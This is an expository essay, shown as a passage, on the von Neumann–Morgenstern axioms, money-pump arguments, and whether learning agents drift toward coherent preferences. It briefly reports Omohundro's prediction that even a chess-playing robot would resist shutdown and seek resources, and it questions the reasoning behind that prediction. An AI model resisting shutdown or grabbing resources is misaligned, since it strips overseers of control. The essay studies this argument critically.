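# Does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem push learning agents toward coherent preferences, and how fast?

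## What the theorem says, and what it would mean for it to exert pressure

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out their theorem in the 1940s in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It applies to agents, such as people, firms or machines, that choose between options with uncertain results. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, called the VNM axioms, the agent chooses as if it had given every possible outcome a number and always took the option with the highest average, with each number weighted by its probability. The numbers are called utilities, and their weighted average is called expected utility. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent.

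Many writers on artificial intelligence go beyond the theorem and argue that capable agents will come under pressure to obey its axioms, because an agent that breaks them can lose things it values and get nothing in return. If they are right, we can use the theorem to predict how advanced machines will behave, whatever their designers intended. But the prediction also depends on facts outside the theorem.

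### Four conditions on preference

An agent's preferences are how it ranks its options. In the theorem, the options are lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A train ticket, for example, might be a lottery with a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of arriving late. A certain outcome is also a lottery, with one outcome that has a probability of 100%.

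Preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone choosing between careers in nursing and music may prefer neither and still not find them equally good. If she did find them equally good, an extra $10 a year for nursing would make her prefer nursing. Many people would still have no preference with the extra $10, which means their preferences are incomplete.

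Transitivity means that if an agent considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it considers A at least as good as C. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about Maurice, whose preferences run in a circle. He would choose Rome over the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

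Independence requires that if an agent prefers A to B, then for any third option C and any probability p above zero, it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". For example, someone who prefers the train to the bus should still prefer the train ticket after hearing that a storm may cancel both.

People break this rule even though it seems harmless. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), adapts a test by the French economist Allais. Given a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Given a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance. But the second choice is just the first with a coin toss added. On heads, the player gets nothing, and on tails, the player faces the first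 choice.

Continuity, roughly, excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B to the gamble when the chance of C is high enough. A person who crosses a busy road for a cheaper coffee accepts a tiny risk of death for a small gain, which fits the axiom, but refusing every such risk, however small, would violate it.

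The textbook lists a fifth condition, that only the final probability of each outcome matters, not the number of stages that lead to it. Defining a lottery as a single list of outcomes and probabilities already implies this condition.

### The theorem and its proof

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. For a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, expected utility is

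EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and u represents the preferences when the agent prefers L to M exactly in those cases where EU(L) is greater than EU(M). The function is unique apart from its unit and its zero point. Temperature scales work the same way: 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as warm" means nothing, although comparisons between differences in temperature do.

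The proof measures every outcome on one scale, the chance of getting the best one. Suppose a finite set of outcomes has a best, b, and a worst, w. Among lotteries that offer only those two, independence implies that the agent prefers whichever gives b the higher chance. For an outcome x strictly between b and w, the agent prefers the lottery when the chance of b is close to 100%, and prefers x when it is close to zero. Completeness means that every such comparison has an answer, and continuity excludes a sudden jump from one answer to the other. So there is exactly one chance of b at which the agent finds the lottery and x equally good, and that chance is u(x).

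The next step is to replace each outcome in a lottery with the gamble between the best outcome b and the worst outcome w that the agent finds equally good. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. The resulting lottery has only b and w as outcomes, and its chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the expected utility of the original lottery. Lotteries reduced this way can differ only in their chance of b, and the agent prefers the one where it is higher. By transitivity, the agent ranks the original lotteries the same way. The converse, that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. Any two expected utilities can be ordered, and mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion cannot reverse the order of their expected utilities.

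Suppose that Maurice's preferences now satisfy the axioms. Rome is his best outcome and home his worst, with the mountains and a nearby lake in between. He finds the mountains exactly as good as a 70% chance of Rome with home otherwise, and the lake as good as a 20% chance. If we set the utility of Rome at 1 and home at 0, the mountains have a utility of 0.7 and the lake 0.2. A friend offers him a choice of two lottery tickets. The first gives an even chance of the mountains or the lake, and the second gives a 40% chance of Rome with home otherwise. The first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 and the second 0.40, so he prefers the first.

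The method also works for outcomes better than the original best one. If Venice becomes an option, and Maurice finds Rome exactly as good as a coin toss between Venice and home, then Venice has a utility of 2, because home has a utility of 0 and Rome has a utility of 1.

No such numbers exist for the people in Allais's test. If the utility of $0 is set at zero, taking the certain million implies that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). Taking the 45% chance implies that 0.45 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides makes 0.9 × u($5 million) greater than u($1 million), which contradicts the first inequality.

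### What is missing from the theorem

Von Neumann's method answered a question about measurement. Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only an order. A person who picks tea over coffee likes tea more, but any number for how much more is arbitrary. Choices between lotteries give the numbers a meaning. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that turning this method into advice requires a premise the theorem does not supply, namely that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.

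The theorem is a conditional that links two descriptions of the same preferences at one moment. It involves no trades, opponents, budget or passage of time, so it also implies nothing about loss. For Maurice, whose preferences are circular, it implies only that no utility function fits them. It doesn't push them toward coherence, just as Pythagoras's theorem, which holds for right-angled triangles, doesn't push other triangles toward a right angle.

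Results of this kind are representation theorems, which show that preferences with certain properties have a certain mathematical form. The conclusion of an argument from loss is instead that an agent without those properties will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, distinguishes between the two kinds but uses the same name for both, which has probably made people more likely to confuse them.

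The theorem therefore exerts pressure only if breaking an axiom also makes the agent worse off and that loss changes the agent. Either condition can fail without the other. A man with circular preferences may never meet anyone who offers him the trades that would exploit them, and a gambler may lose every week for forty years and keep gambling.

### Who claimed more, and on what grounds

The stronger claim owes much to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-rewriting programs. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he described the expected utility theorem as stating that an agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit". This misdescribes the theorem, which does not involve resources.

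Omohundro (2007) had been more careful six weeks earlier, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. He conceded that an AI which had evolved in some complicated way need not obey anyone's list of axioms, so he had rebuilt the argument on "vulnerabilities", places where an agent uses up resources for no benefit by its own standards. For example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste fuel driving in circles. He still went on to claim that self-improvement removes such vulnerabilities, and so all self-improving systems converge on expected utility. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, made the same prediction in a formal paper. Omohundro (2008) built on this prediction to argue that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, which explains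 why people who worry about AI took such an interest in the theorem.

His argument does not defend completeness, though. The vulnerabilities he describes are circular preferences and losing bets, and an agent that does not rank nursing against music has neither.

Yudkowsky put the claim in its most general form when he wrote that failing to look like an expected utility maximizer "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". Readers often overlook the qualifications in the same essay. He concedes in a footnote that nothing in it is really a coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and he concludes only that if humans cannot see an advanced AI going in circles, expected utility is the obvious default model of it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what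 people intend, also discuss a related version in which the pressure grows roughly in step with an agent's capabilities. That version includes a rate, but the theorem does not determine it.

Critics questioned whether the theorem drives agents to maximize expected utility before they questioned whether it is about exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer, but it still describes the theorem, as Omohundro did, as a result about exploitation.

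The results that these writers cite don't support the first step either, though one group of them does concern loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's stated probabilities, that together guarantee the agent a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that an agent is open to a Dutch book whenever its stated probabilities break the rules of probability. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who gives heads 60% and tails 70% will trade a whole apple for a promise of 0.8 of an apple if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, because they value that promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

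| Theorem | Starting point | Conclusion | Place of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | The agent maximizes expected utility | None |
| Savage | Preferences over actions satisfy a different set of axioms, with no probabilities at the outset | The agent maximizes expected utility, using probabilities that follow from its preferences | None |
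| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions satisfy another set of axioms | The agent maximizes a form of expected utility | None |
| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities | None |
| Dutch book theorems | The agent bets at its own stated probabilities | Incoherent beliefs expose it to a sure loss | Central, but for beliefs only |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Preferences are already complete and transitive | A policy that escapes domination maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | Central, once completeness and transitivity are in place |

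None of these theorems establishes the stronger claim that any agent without a utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Wald's theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument, but it assumes two of the properties at issue. The Dutch book theorems do not constrain preferences, so an agent could have coherent beliefs about every coin and horse race and still have no settled preference between nursing and music.

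Defenders can reply that every theorem has assumptions and that simple results do lead from avoiding loss to consistency. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for every switch between two situations. If no round trip ever costs it money overall, its preferences cannot run in a circle, because three switches in a circle, each worth paying for, would add up to a loss. This is a genuine theorem about loss, but it rules out only circular preferences, which falls well short of expected utility. The dispute over the word "theorem" is partly verbal, but the result does not show that avoiding loss requires complete preferences, because an agent with a price for every switch already has them.

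The remaining arguments for the axioms on preference rely on extra assumptions about how an agent handles a series of offers. The best known are money pumps, in which an agent accepts each trade in a series but ends up with less than it could have kept for free. Philosophers dispute whether any of these arguments works for the completeness axiom.

### How a cost could change an agent

Another, more basic objection is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out. A creature that lies twitching on the ground is coherent if it values precisely that series of twitches. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has lost nothing if she wanted a visit. If every sequence of actions is coherent under some utility function, coherence would seem to exert no pressure on behaviour.

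Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the test applies to what an agent actually wants, not to whether an observer can invent a utility function that makes its behaviour look coherent. In her example, an assistant program offers $5 a week for a gym membership, agrees to pay $7 for one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If the program wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it enjoys talking to the salesman. Grace adds that coherence can matter without making any behaviour impossible, as long as it makes some kinds more likely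 than others. Her reply works for agents that have something like preferences inside them, which is an assumption about how they are built.

Grace names three ways these losses could then push agents toward coherence. The agent may notice the waste and reform its own preferences. The process that produces the agent may favour coherence, either because designers correct the agent's mistakes or because a selection procedure rewards success. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. None of these requires anyone to know the theorem, because the incentives operate through lost money, time or offspring.

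The routes may differ in speed. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have outbred the others. Evolution corrects only the mistakes the environment exposes, but on Omohundro's account, a system that can inspect itself might look for weaknesses in situations it has never met.

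Self-reform also has demanding preconditions, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in the relation between thousands of separate preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must respond by becoming coherent, when it might equally conclude that losing the money was fine because every trade along the way was good. It must also be able to alter its preferences. Where these conditions fail, an agent can have an incentive to become coherent for years without changing.

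Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, goes further and describes a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Nothing inside the machine pushes it toward coherence unless one of the reflexes leads it to examine itself, although its owner might still replace it with a better machine.

An agent that notices an inconsistency and changes its preferences to fix it can still end up with incoherent preferences. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, finds bananas and oranges equally good, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently in relation to pears and decides to value the two equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers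 pears to apples. She guesses that such changes are rarer than helpful ones, but says she does not know.

Any pressure toward coherent preferences therefore varies in strength and direction from one system to another. For any given system, Grace writes, "there is an empirical answer to how fast that would happen". The one long-running case she cites suggests that it can be slow, since people still give inconsistent answers to Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Grace is wary of reading much into this. Well-designed computers have quickly matched abilities that took humans that long to acquire, and the difficulty of reform depends on the machinery available for it. In human evolution, some forces may also have worked against coherence, since a social animal can benefit from a little hypocrisy.

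## How a violation of each axiom can be turned into a loss

An agent loses something from an incoherent preference only when it receives the right offers, and the standard way to construct such offers is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) tries to build one against violations of each VNM axiom. He claims to have one for three of the axioms and something close to one for continuity. The constructions rely on different assumptions about the agent, so some violations are much easier to exploit than others.

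### Transitivity

The best-known money pump dates from 1955, when the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues described a Mr S. choosing among three university posts (quoted in Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*). A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr S. prefers A to B and B to C, perhaps because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

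Suppose Mr S. holds post A, and the head of department charges him one cent for each swap, which is the pump's margin. He pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He now has the post he started with and three cents less. His preferences have not changed, so he is willing to repeat the swaps, and a thousand rounds would cost him $30. In the original story the margin is $25.

Mr S. can't avoid the loss just by being unwilling to pay. If he really prefers one post to another, there should be some sum, however small, that he would give up to get it, and the head of department can charge less than that. Even if he cared only about whole coins, he could pay by accepting a small chance of losing one.

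But the simple pump works only if Mr S. doesn't look ahead. Suppose he knows that there will be three offers and that they stop as soon as he refuses one. He can then work backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. If he reaches that offer, he will hold B and will pay a third cent to swap it for A. So accepting the second offer leads to A at a total cost of three cents, while refusing it leaves him with C at a cost of one cent. He prefers C, so he would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between A for free and C for one cent. He takes C, a post he prefers to the one he had, and makes no further trades.

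Foresight doesn't protect Mr S. from every series of offers. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz, 2014) describes a pump in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses. The pump always lasts three rounds. If Mr S. never swaps, he keeps A for free. One swap gives him C for one cent, two give him B for two cents, and three give him A for three cents. He prefers each of these results to the one before it.

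In the last round he will swap, because one more swap always gets him something he prefers and no further offers follow. He knows this in the second round, so he is choosing between one and two swaps in total if he declined the first offer, or between two and three if he accepted it. Either way he prefers the larger number. In the first round he is therefore choosing between two swaps in total and three, and he prefers three. He ends up with A and three cents less, even though he foresaw every offer.

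For this calculation, Mr S. has to assume that he would choose sensibly at every point in the series, including points he could reach only by making a mistake. If he thought one mistake might lead to others, he could predict different later choices, and the first trade might no longer look attractive.

Gustafsson therefore prefers a pump that he developed with Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter asks for the money at the start. Mr S. holds A and will receive up to three offers, which stop as soon as he accepts one:

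1. Pay one cent and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, for free.
3. Swap A for C, for free.

If he reached the third offer, he would accept it, because he prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A for one cent and B for free. He prefers A by more than a cent, so he pays. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but he knows he would accept the third.

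In this series, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the offers. The argument therefore needs the much weaker assumption that Mr S. trusts himself at points he can reach without making a mistake. The same design works for circles of preferences of any length. If adding a few cents to every option would not change his preferences, the exploiter can also add earlier stages with higher prices, until Mr S. pays more than $1 million to keep what he already had.

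So far the agent has strictly preferred one option at every step of the circle, but transitivity also excludes some patterns that include ties. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and money. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can tell three lumps from one and prefers three. She is indifferent between cups that differ by one lump, so no one can charge her for swapping them.

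Gustafsson breaks the ties with small sums of money. Suppose she still prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. She prefers one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, because they taste the same to her and the first is cheaper. For the same reason, she prefers two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents. These preferences form a cycle, so the pump that worked on Mr S. also works on her.

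A defender of the agent's preferences could say that a cent doesn't break her ties, just as someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston whether or not Boston costs an extra dollar. But then her ties behave like gaps in her ranking, and Gustafsson can treat them like a failure of completeness.

### Completeness

Suppose the person from earlier who can't rank a career in nursing against one in music has a nursing post (A). The same post with $10 less pay is A-minus, and a post in music is B. She prefers A to A-minus, but she has no preference between B and either of them.

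Someone offers her B in exchange for A. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A-minus in exchange for B. She doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so she may accept again. If she does, she has the nursing post she started with and $10 less.

Mr S. goes against one of his preferences when he refuses a trade, but she can refuse either trade without going against any of hers. If she accepts B and keeps it, she has lost nothing by her own standards, and the other person has only exchanged one post for another. She would end up with A-minus one time in four if she tossed a coin for each choice, and would never lose anything if she always kept what she had. Gustafsson calls a pump like this "non-forcing" and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit someone.

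Some gaps don't even create this possibility. If we take an agent with coherent preferences and relabel all its ties as gaps, it will be exactly as hard to exploit as before. A gap makes a practical difference only if it remains after a small change in one of the options, as the gap between nursing and music does.

Gustafsson argues for a rule of precaution to turn "may" into "must". Suppose an agent can either keep A now or move on to a choice between A-minus and B, and she doesn't prefer B to A-minus. Under the rule, she must keep A.

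Gustafsson's argument for the rule starts with the case in which she moves on and picks A-minus. She made a mistake, because she could have kept A. The mistake was moving on, since by her second choice A was no longer available and she had no preference for B over A-minus. He adds that whether a choice is a mistake can't depend on what she does afterwards, so moving on is a mistake even if she would have picked B.

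The rule protects her from the simple pump, because she now refuses the first trade. But it also makes her vulnerable to a longer one. She again holds A, and the offers stop when she accepts one:

1. Pay $10 and keep nursing.
2. Pay $20 and keep nursing.
3. Swap nursing for music, for free.
4. Swap nursing for music and pay $10.

At the fourth offer she might choose either option, because she doesn't rank them. So if she refuses the third offer, she could end up with music at $10 less, and she can't get anything she prefers to music at full pay, which she would have by accepting. The rule therefore tells her to accept the third offer. That makes her choice at the second offer one between nursing at $20 less and music, and she might choose either, because she doesn't rank those either. So if she refuses the first offer, she could end up with nursing at $20 less, and she can't get anything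 she prefers to nursing at $10 less. She therefore pays the $10, although she would have kept her post at full pay if she had refused all four offers.

This pump forces the loss only if the rule of precaution is right. One objection is that she may know how she will choose. If she is certain that she always picks music when she has no preference, moving on carries no risk of ending up with A-minus. Gustafsson replies that nothing would be wrong with breaking this habit, because a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead. Critics who think that an agent may let its past choices guide it reject this assumption. Even if he is right that she could break the habit without being irrational, she may still keep it, and an agent that keeps to a harmless habit won't lose the $10 through the simple pump.

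The argument also has more premises than the others. Gustafsson lists ten, compared with six for the argument against circular preferences, although some of the ten are needed only to support the rule of precaution.

He does remove one common worry about completeness, that no finite mind could rank every pair of options in advance. An agent needs only a method that produces a ranking whenever it compares two options, just as a pocket calculator can add two numbers without storing every possible sum. A machine could easily meet this condition, and so could a person who has never thought about most of the choices she could face.

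### Independence

The best-known violations of independence come from Allais's lotteries, which he published in 1953. The adapted version described earlier used a coin toss, but the original numbers are more useful here. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with the following prizes:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
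| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. But on tickets 1 to 11, L1 offers the same prizes as L3, and L2 offers the same prizes as L4. The pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in each pair offer the same prize. Independence implies that this column shouldn't affect the choice.

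Someone could exploit this inconsistency with two trades. The agent holds L3, an 11% chance of $1 million, and pays $1 to swap it for L4, a 10% chance of $5 million. Someone then draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is 11 or lower. If the number is higher, which happens 89% of the time, the agent gets nothing, as it would have with L3, and has lost the $1 it paid. If the number is 11 or lower, the agent has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and it pays another $1 to swap that chance for a certain $1 million. It ends up with $999,998, when L3 would have given it the full $1 million. Whichever ticket is drawn, the agent is worse off than if it had kept L3, by an average of $1.11 a round.

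The last swap works only if the agent also prefers a certain $1 million to a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Someone could give both Allais answers, preferring L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, without having this preference. But many people probably have it, since most people in the adapted test take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million.

An agent with foresight avoids this pump by keeping L3. It can see that if the number is 11 or lower, it will swap back and end up with L3 and less money.

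The exploiter can respond by starting the agent with L4. The agent knows that if the number is 11 or lower, it will be offered a certain $1 million in exchange for its 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and that it will accept. Waiting therefore amounts to holding L3. The agent prefers L4 to L3 even after paying $1, so it pays $1 now for a version of L4 with no later swap. In every case it ends up $1 worse off than if it had refused both offers. An agent with foresight thus pays to prevent a swap it would later want to make, rather than paying to swap back and forth.

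Gustafsson has another money pump for an agent that gives the two Allais answers but lacks the further preference. The agent holds a ticket that gives it L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, it can pay $2 to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1. In both cases it prefers the new lottery by more than $2, so it will swap.

But those swaps leave the agent's overall chances unchanged. A coin toss between L3 and L2 gives a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does a coin toss between L4 and L1. Before the toss, then, the agent can see that it will pay $2 for the chances it already has. It would be better off paying $1 now to keep its original ticket and receive no later offers, so it pays. Once again, it has paid for something it could have kept by refusing every offer.

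This version assumes only that, when two gambles offer the same chances, the agent prefers the one that leaves it with more money. Even people who dislike risk would find this hard to reject. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle of the same kind.

Independence also excludes one pattern that these pumps can't exploit directly. Suppose someone prefers the train to the bus, but becomes indifferent between the tickets when she hears that a storm may cancel both. Suppose also that she would still prefer the train without the storm risk if its ticket cost a cent more. At that higher price, she prefers the bus when there is a risk of a storm, because the extra cent breaks the tie. The pump for L4 can exploit this reversal, but deriving the reversal from the tie requires transitivity.

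### Continuity

Gustafsson's example of a violation of continuity is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but who would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. Suppose she holds a lottery that gives her two candy bars unless she dies, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A seller offers to remove the risk for one cent. She pays, because she prefers two bars minus a cent to one bar, and one bar to any lottery that might kill her.

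She would pay the same cent to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, or any smaller one. An agent that maximizes expected utility might also pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of death, but it would pay only about a thousandth as much to avoid a risk a thousand times smaller. The seller can therefore charge her a fixed sum for a service that will almost certainly make no difference.

Gustafsson also describes the opposite case, an agent that prefers any chance of the best outcome, however small, to a middling outcome for certain. This agent will pay a fixed sum for a chance that the seller can make as small as he likes.

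The first agent pays to remove a risk and the second pays to gain a chance. Each gets something it wanted and couldn't have kept for free. To count these purchases as irrational, Gustafsson needs the extra principle that a rational agent doesn't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in its prospects. He admits that this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary money pumps. An agent that regards death as infinitely worse than losing a candy bar would reject it, and he accepts that such a difference might justify the payments.

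There is also a technical reason to expect no better argument for continuity. Gustafsson cites a rule that compares lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome and considers better outcomes only to break ties. An agent that follows this rule violates continuity, but its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and no one can pump it for a sure loss. So avoiding sure losses isn't enough to make an agent satisfy all four axioms.

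### What the pumps assume

All these constructions assume that the agent knows in advance which offers it will receive. Otherwise it might lose money only because the exploiter knew more, which can happen even to an agent with coherent preferences. The exploiter also has to know the agent's preferences. Rabinowicz similarly argues that if the bookmaker in a Dutch book must know the agent's probabilities but may not know more than the agent does, then the agent must know its own probabilities too, which is not a trivial requirement.

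The pumps with several stages also assume that the agent judges each choice only by what can still happen. Gustafsson compares a lost opportunity to a sunk cost. If Mr S. has already given up A, having once had it for free is no reason to refuse to pay for it now. Most attempts to keep incoherent preferences and still avoid the loss reject this assumption.

The agent must also prefer more money to less when two options are otherwise the same, and small payments must not change its other preferences. The exploiter could take time, fuel or computer memory instead of money, provided that the agent wants more of it. If an agent doesn't care about money, losing it for nothing isn't a sign that its preferences are faulty.

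Preferences must also stay the same throughout the series. Mr S. might get tired of paying and decide that he never liked the assistant professorship, which would end the pump. Gustafsson doesn't count this as an objection, because Mr S. would escape by giving up the preferences that the argument criticizes.

A less obvious assumption is about how outcomes are described. Maurice, the reluctant traveller, could deny that his preferences are circular. Staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is the mountains, but not when it is Rome, so he could say that these are two different outcomes. That seems reasonable in his case, but if agents could always divide outcomes this way, no choices would count as incoherent. The same problem arose with the creature that values its own twitches. Gustafsson responds by treating two outcomes as the same when a rational agent would have to be indifferent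 between them. This requires a judgment about what it is rational to care about, and the axioms don't provide one.

The arguments also have to come in a certain order, because some of them rely on axioms that others are supposed to establish:

| Axiom | What the agent pays for | Axioms that must already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Keeping what it already had, if the rule of precaution is right | None |
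| Transitivity | Keeping what it already had | None for circles of strict preference; completeness for the full axiom |
| Independence | Preventing its own later swap | None for outright reversals; completeness and transitivity for the full axiom |
| Continuity | An arbitrarily small change in its prospects | Completeness, transitivity and independence |

This order makes the dispute about completeness more important, because if the argument for completeness fails, the arguments for the full versions of the other three axioms lose a premise. The pumps against Mr S. and against people who give the Allais answers would still work. But an agent could avoid all of these pumps and still have no utility function, because it leaves some options unranked.

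### A practical danger or a fault in the preferences

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz worked together on the money pump in which Mr S. pays at the start, but they disagree about what such pumps show. Gustafsson takes the loss as evidence of a fault in the preferences. He writes that his argument "does not aim to show that having acyclic preferences is useful". On his view, it is irrelevant how often anyone meets a money pump, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck. If an agent's preferences would force it to act irrationally in some possible situation, he considers them irrational in every situation.

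The philosopher David Lewis took a similar view of Dutch books. Levy quotes him as saying that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him. Lewis thought the real problem was that an agent open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

If the fault is in the preferences, we should be able to show it without any trades, as Gustafsson tried to do in 2013. Suppose Mr S. has to choose one of the three posts in a single decision. Whatever he picks, he prefers another post, so no choice satisfies him. Levy objects that preferences between two options at a time don't determine what someone prefers when all three are available. Maurice might happily choose Rome from the full list, because visiting Rome would not make him look like a coward. Or he might pick at random. If Levy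 is right, much of the evidence that the preferences are at fault depends on there being an exploiter.

Rabinowicz draws the more modest conclusion that an agent should have coherent preferences if it makes its decisions one at a time. He argues that only a "disunified" agent, one that decides about each offer separately, can fall victim to a pump. An agent that could settle the whole series in a single decision would see that refusing everything is better than paying three cents to get back to A, so it would not pay, even with circular preferences. Rabinowicz thinks agents usually do decide one at a time when offers arrive at different times, because planning everything in advance is difficult and people have limited control over what they will do later.

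Isaac Levi, another philosopher, thought that even this was too much. When Mr S. receives the first offer, he can't choose to refuse them all, because he can only predict what he will do later, not control it. So he never picks an option that is worse than another available to him at the time. Levi compared the loss to a tax on circular preferences, and saw no general reason to change what one wants to avoid a tax.

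Gustafsson would reply that Mr S. can't count on himself to refuse because his preferences are circular. Rabinowicz instead answers Levi by supposing that Mr S. is able to decide about the whole series at the start but, like most people, doesn't think about it that way. Mr S. then misses a better course of action that is available to him. But Rabinowicz agrees with Levi that it would be unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter what that required. An agent might accept an occasional small loss rather than give up preferences that it has good reasons to keep.

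This disagreement affects how pumps could produce pressure toward coherence. Training and competition can respond only to losses that actually happen, so only a pump's practical danger matters there, and a pump that no agent ever meets has no effect. A fault that causes no loss could still lead an agent to change if the agent examined its own preferences, cared about being rational, and accepted Gustafsson's view of the fault rather than Levi's.

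## How an agent can keep such preferences and still avoid the loss

An agent can avoid most money pumps without changing its preferences, either by keeping to a plan it made earlier or by taking into account what it has already turned down. Both methods change how it handles a series of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that such a series can serve someone badly even when each choice in it looks right.

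### Keeping to a plan

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, adopts one, and carries it out even if it would later rather do something else.

Planning alone isn't enough, as the case of Mr S. shows. He prefers post A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose he holds A and knows he will be able to swap A for C for free, then C for B for free, and then B for A for one cent. Before the first offer, he compares the four possible results: A, B or C for free, and A for one cent. His preferences run in a circle, so for each result there is another he prefers. But he can rule out A for one cent, since A for free is better and also beats everything that A for one cent beats. Under a rule that Gustafsson considers for such cases, Mr S. may aim for any of the other three.

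Suppose he aims for B and makes the two free swaps. He can now pay one cent to swap B for A. If he reconsiders, he compares only the outcomes still open to him, and he prefers A, even after paying one cent, to B. So he pays, although he planned not to. If he is resolute, he refuses and keeps B at no cost.

Resolute choice also protects people who give the Allais answers. An agent that only looks ahead expects that it will later swap a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million for a certain $1 million, so it pays $1 to prevent the swap. A resolute agent plans to refuse the swap and pays nothing. But about one time in nine, the draw leads to that offer, and the agent must turn down a certain $1 million that it now prefers.

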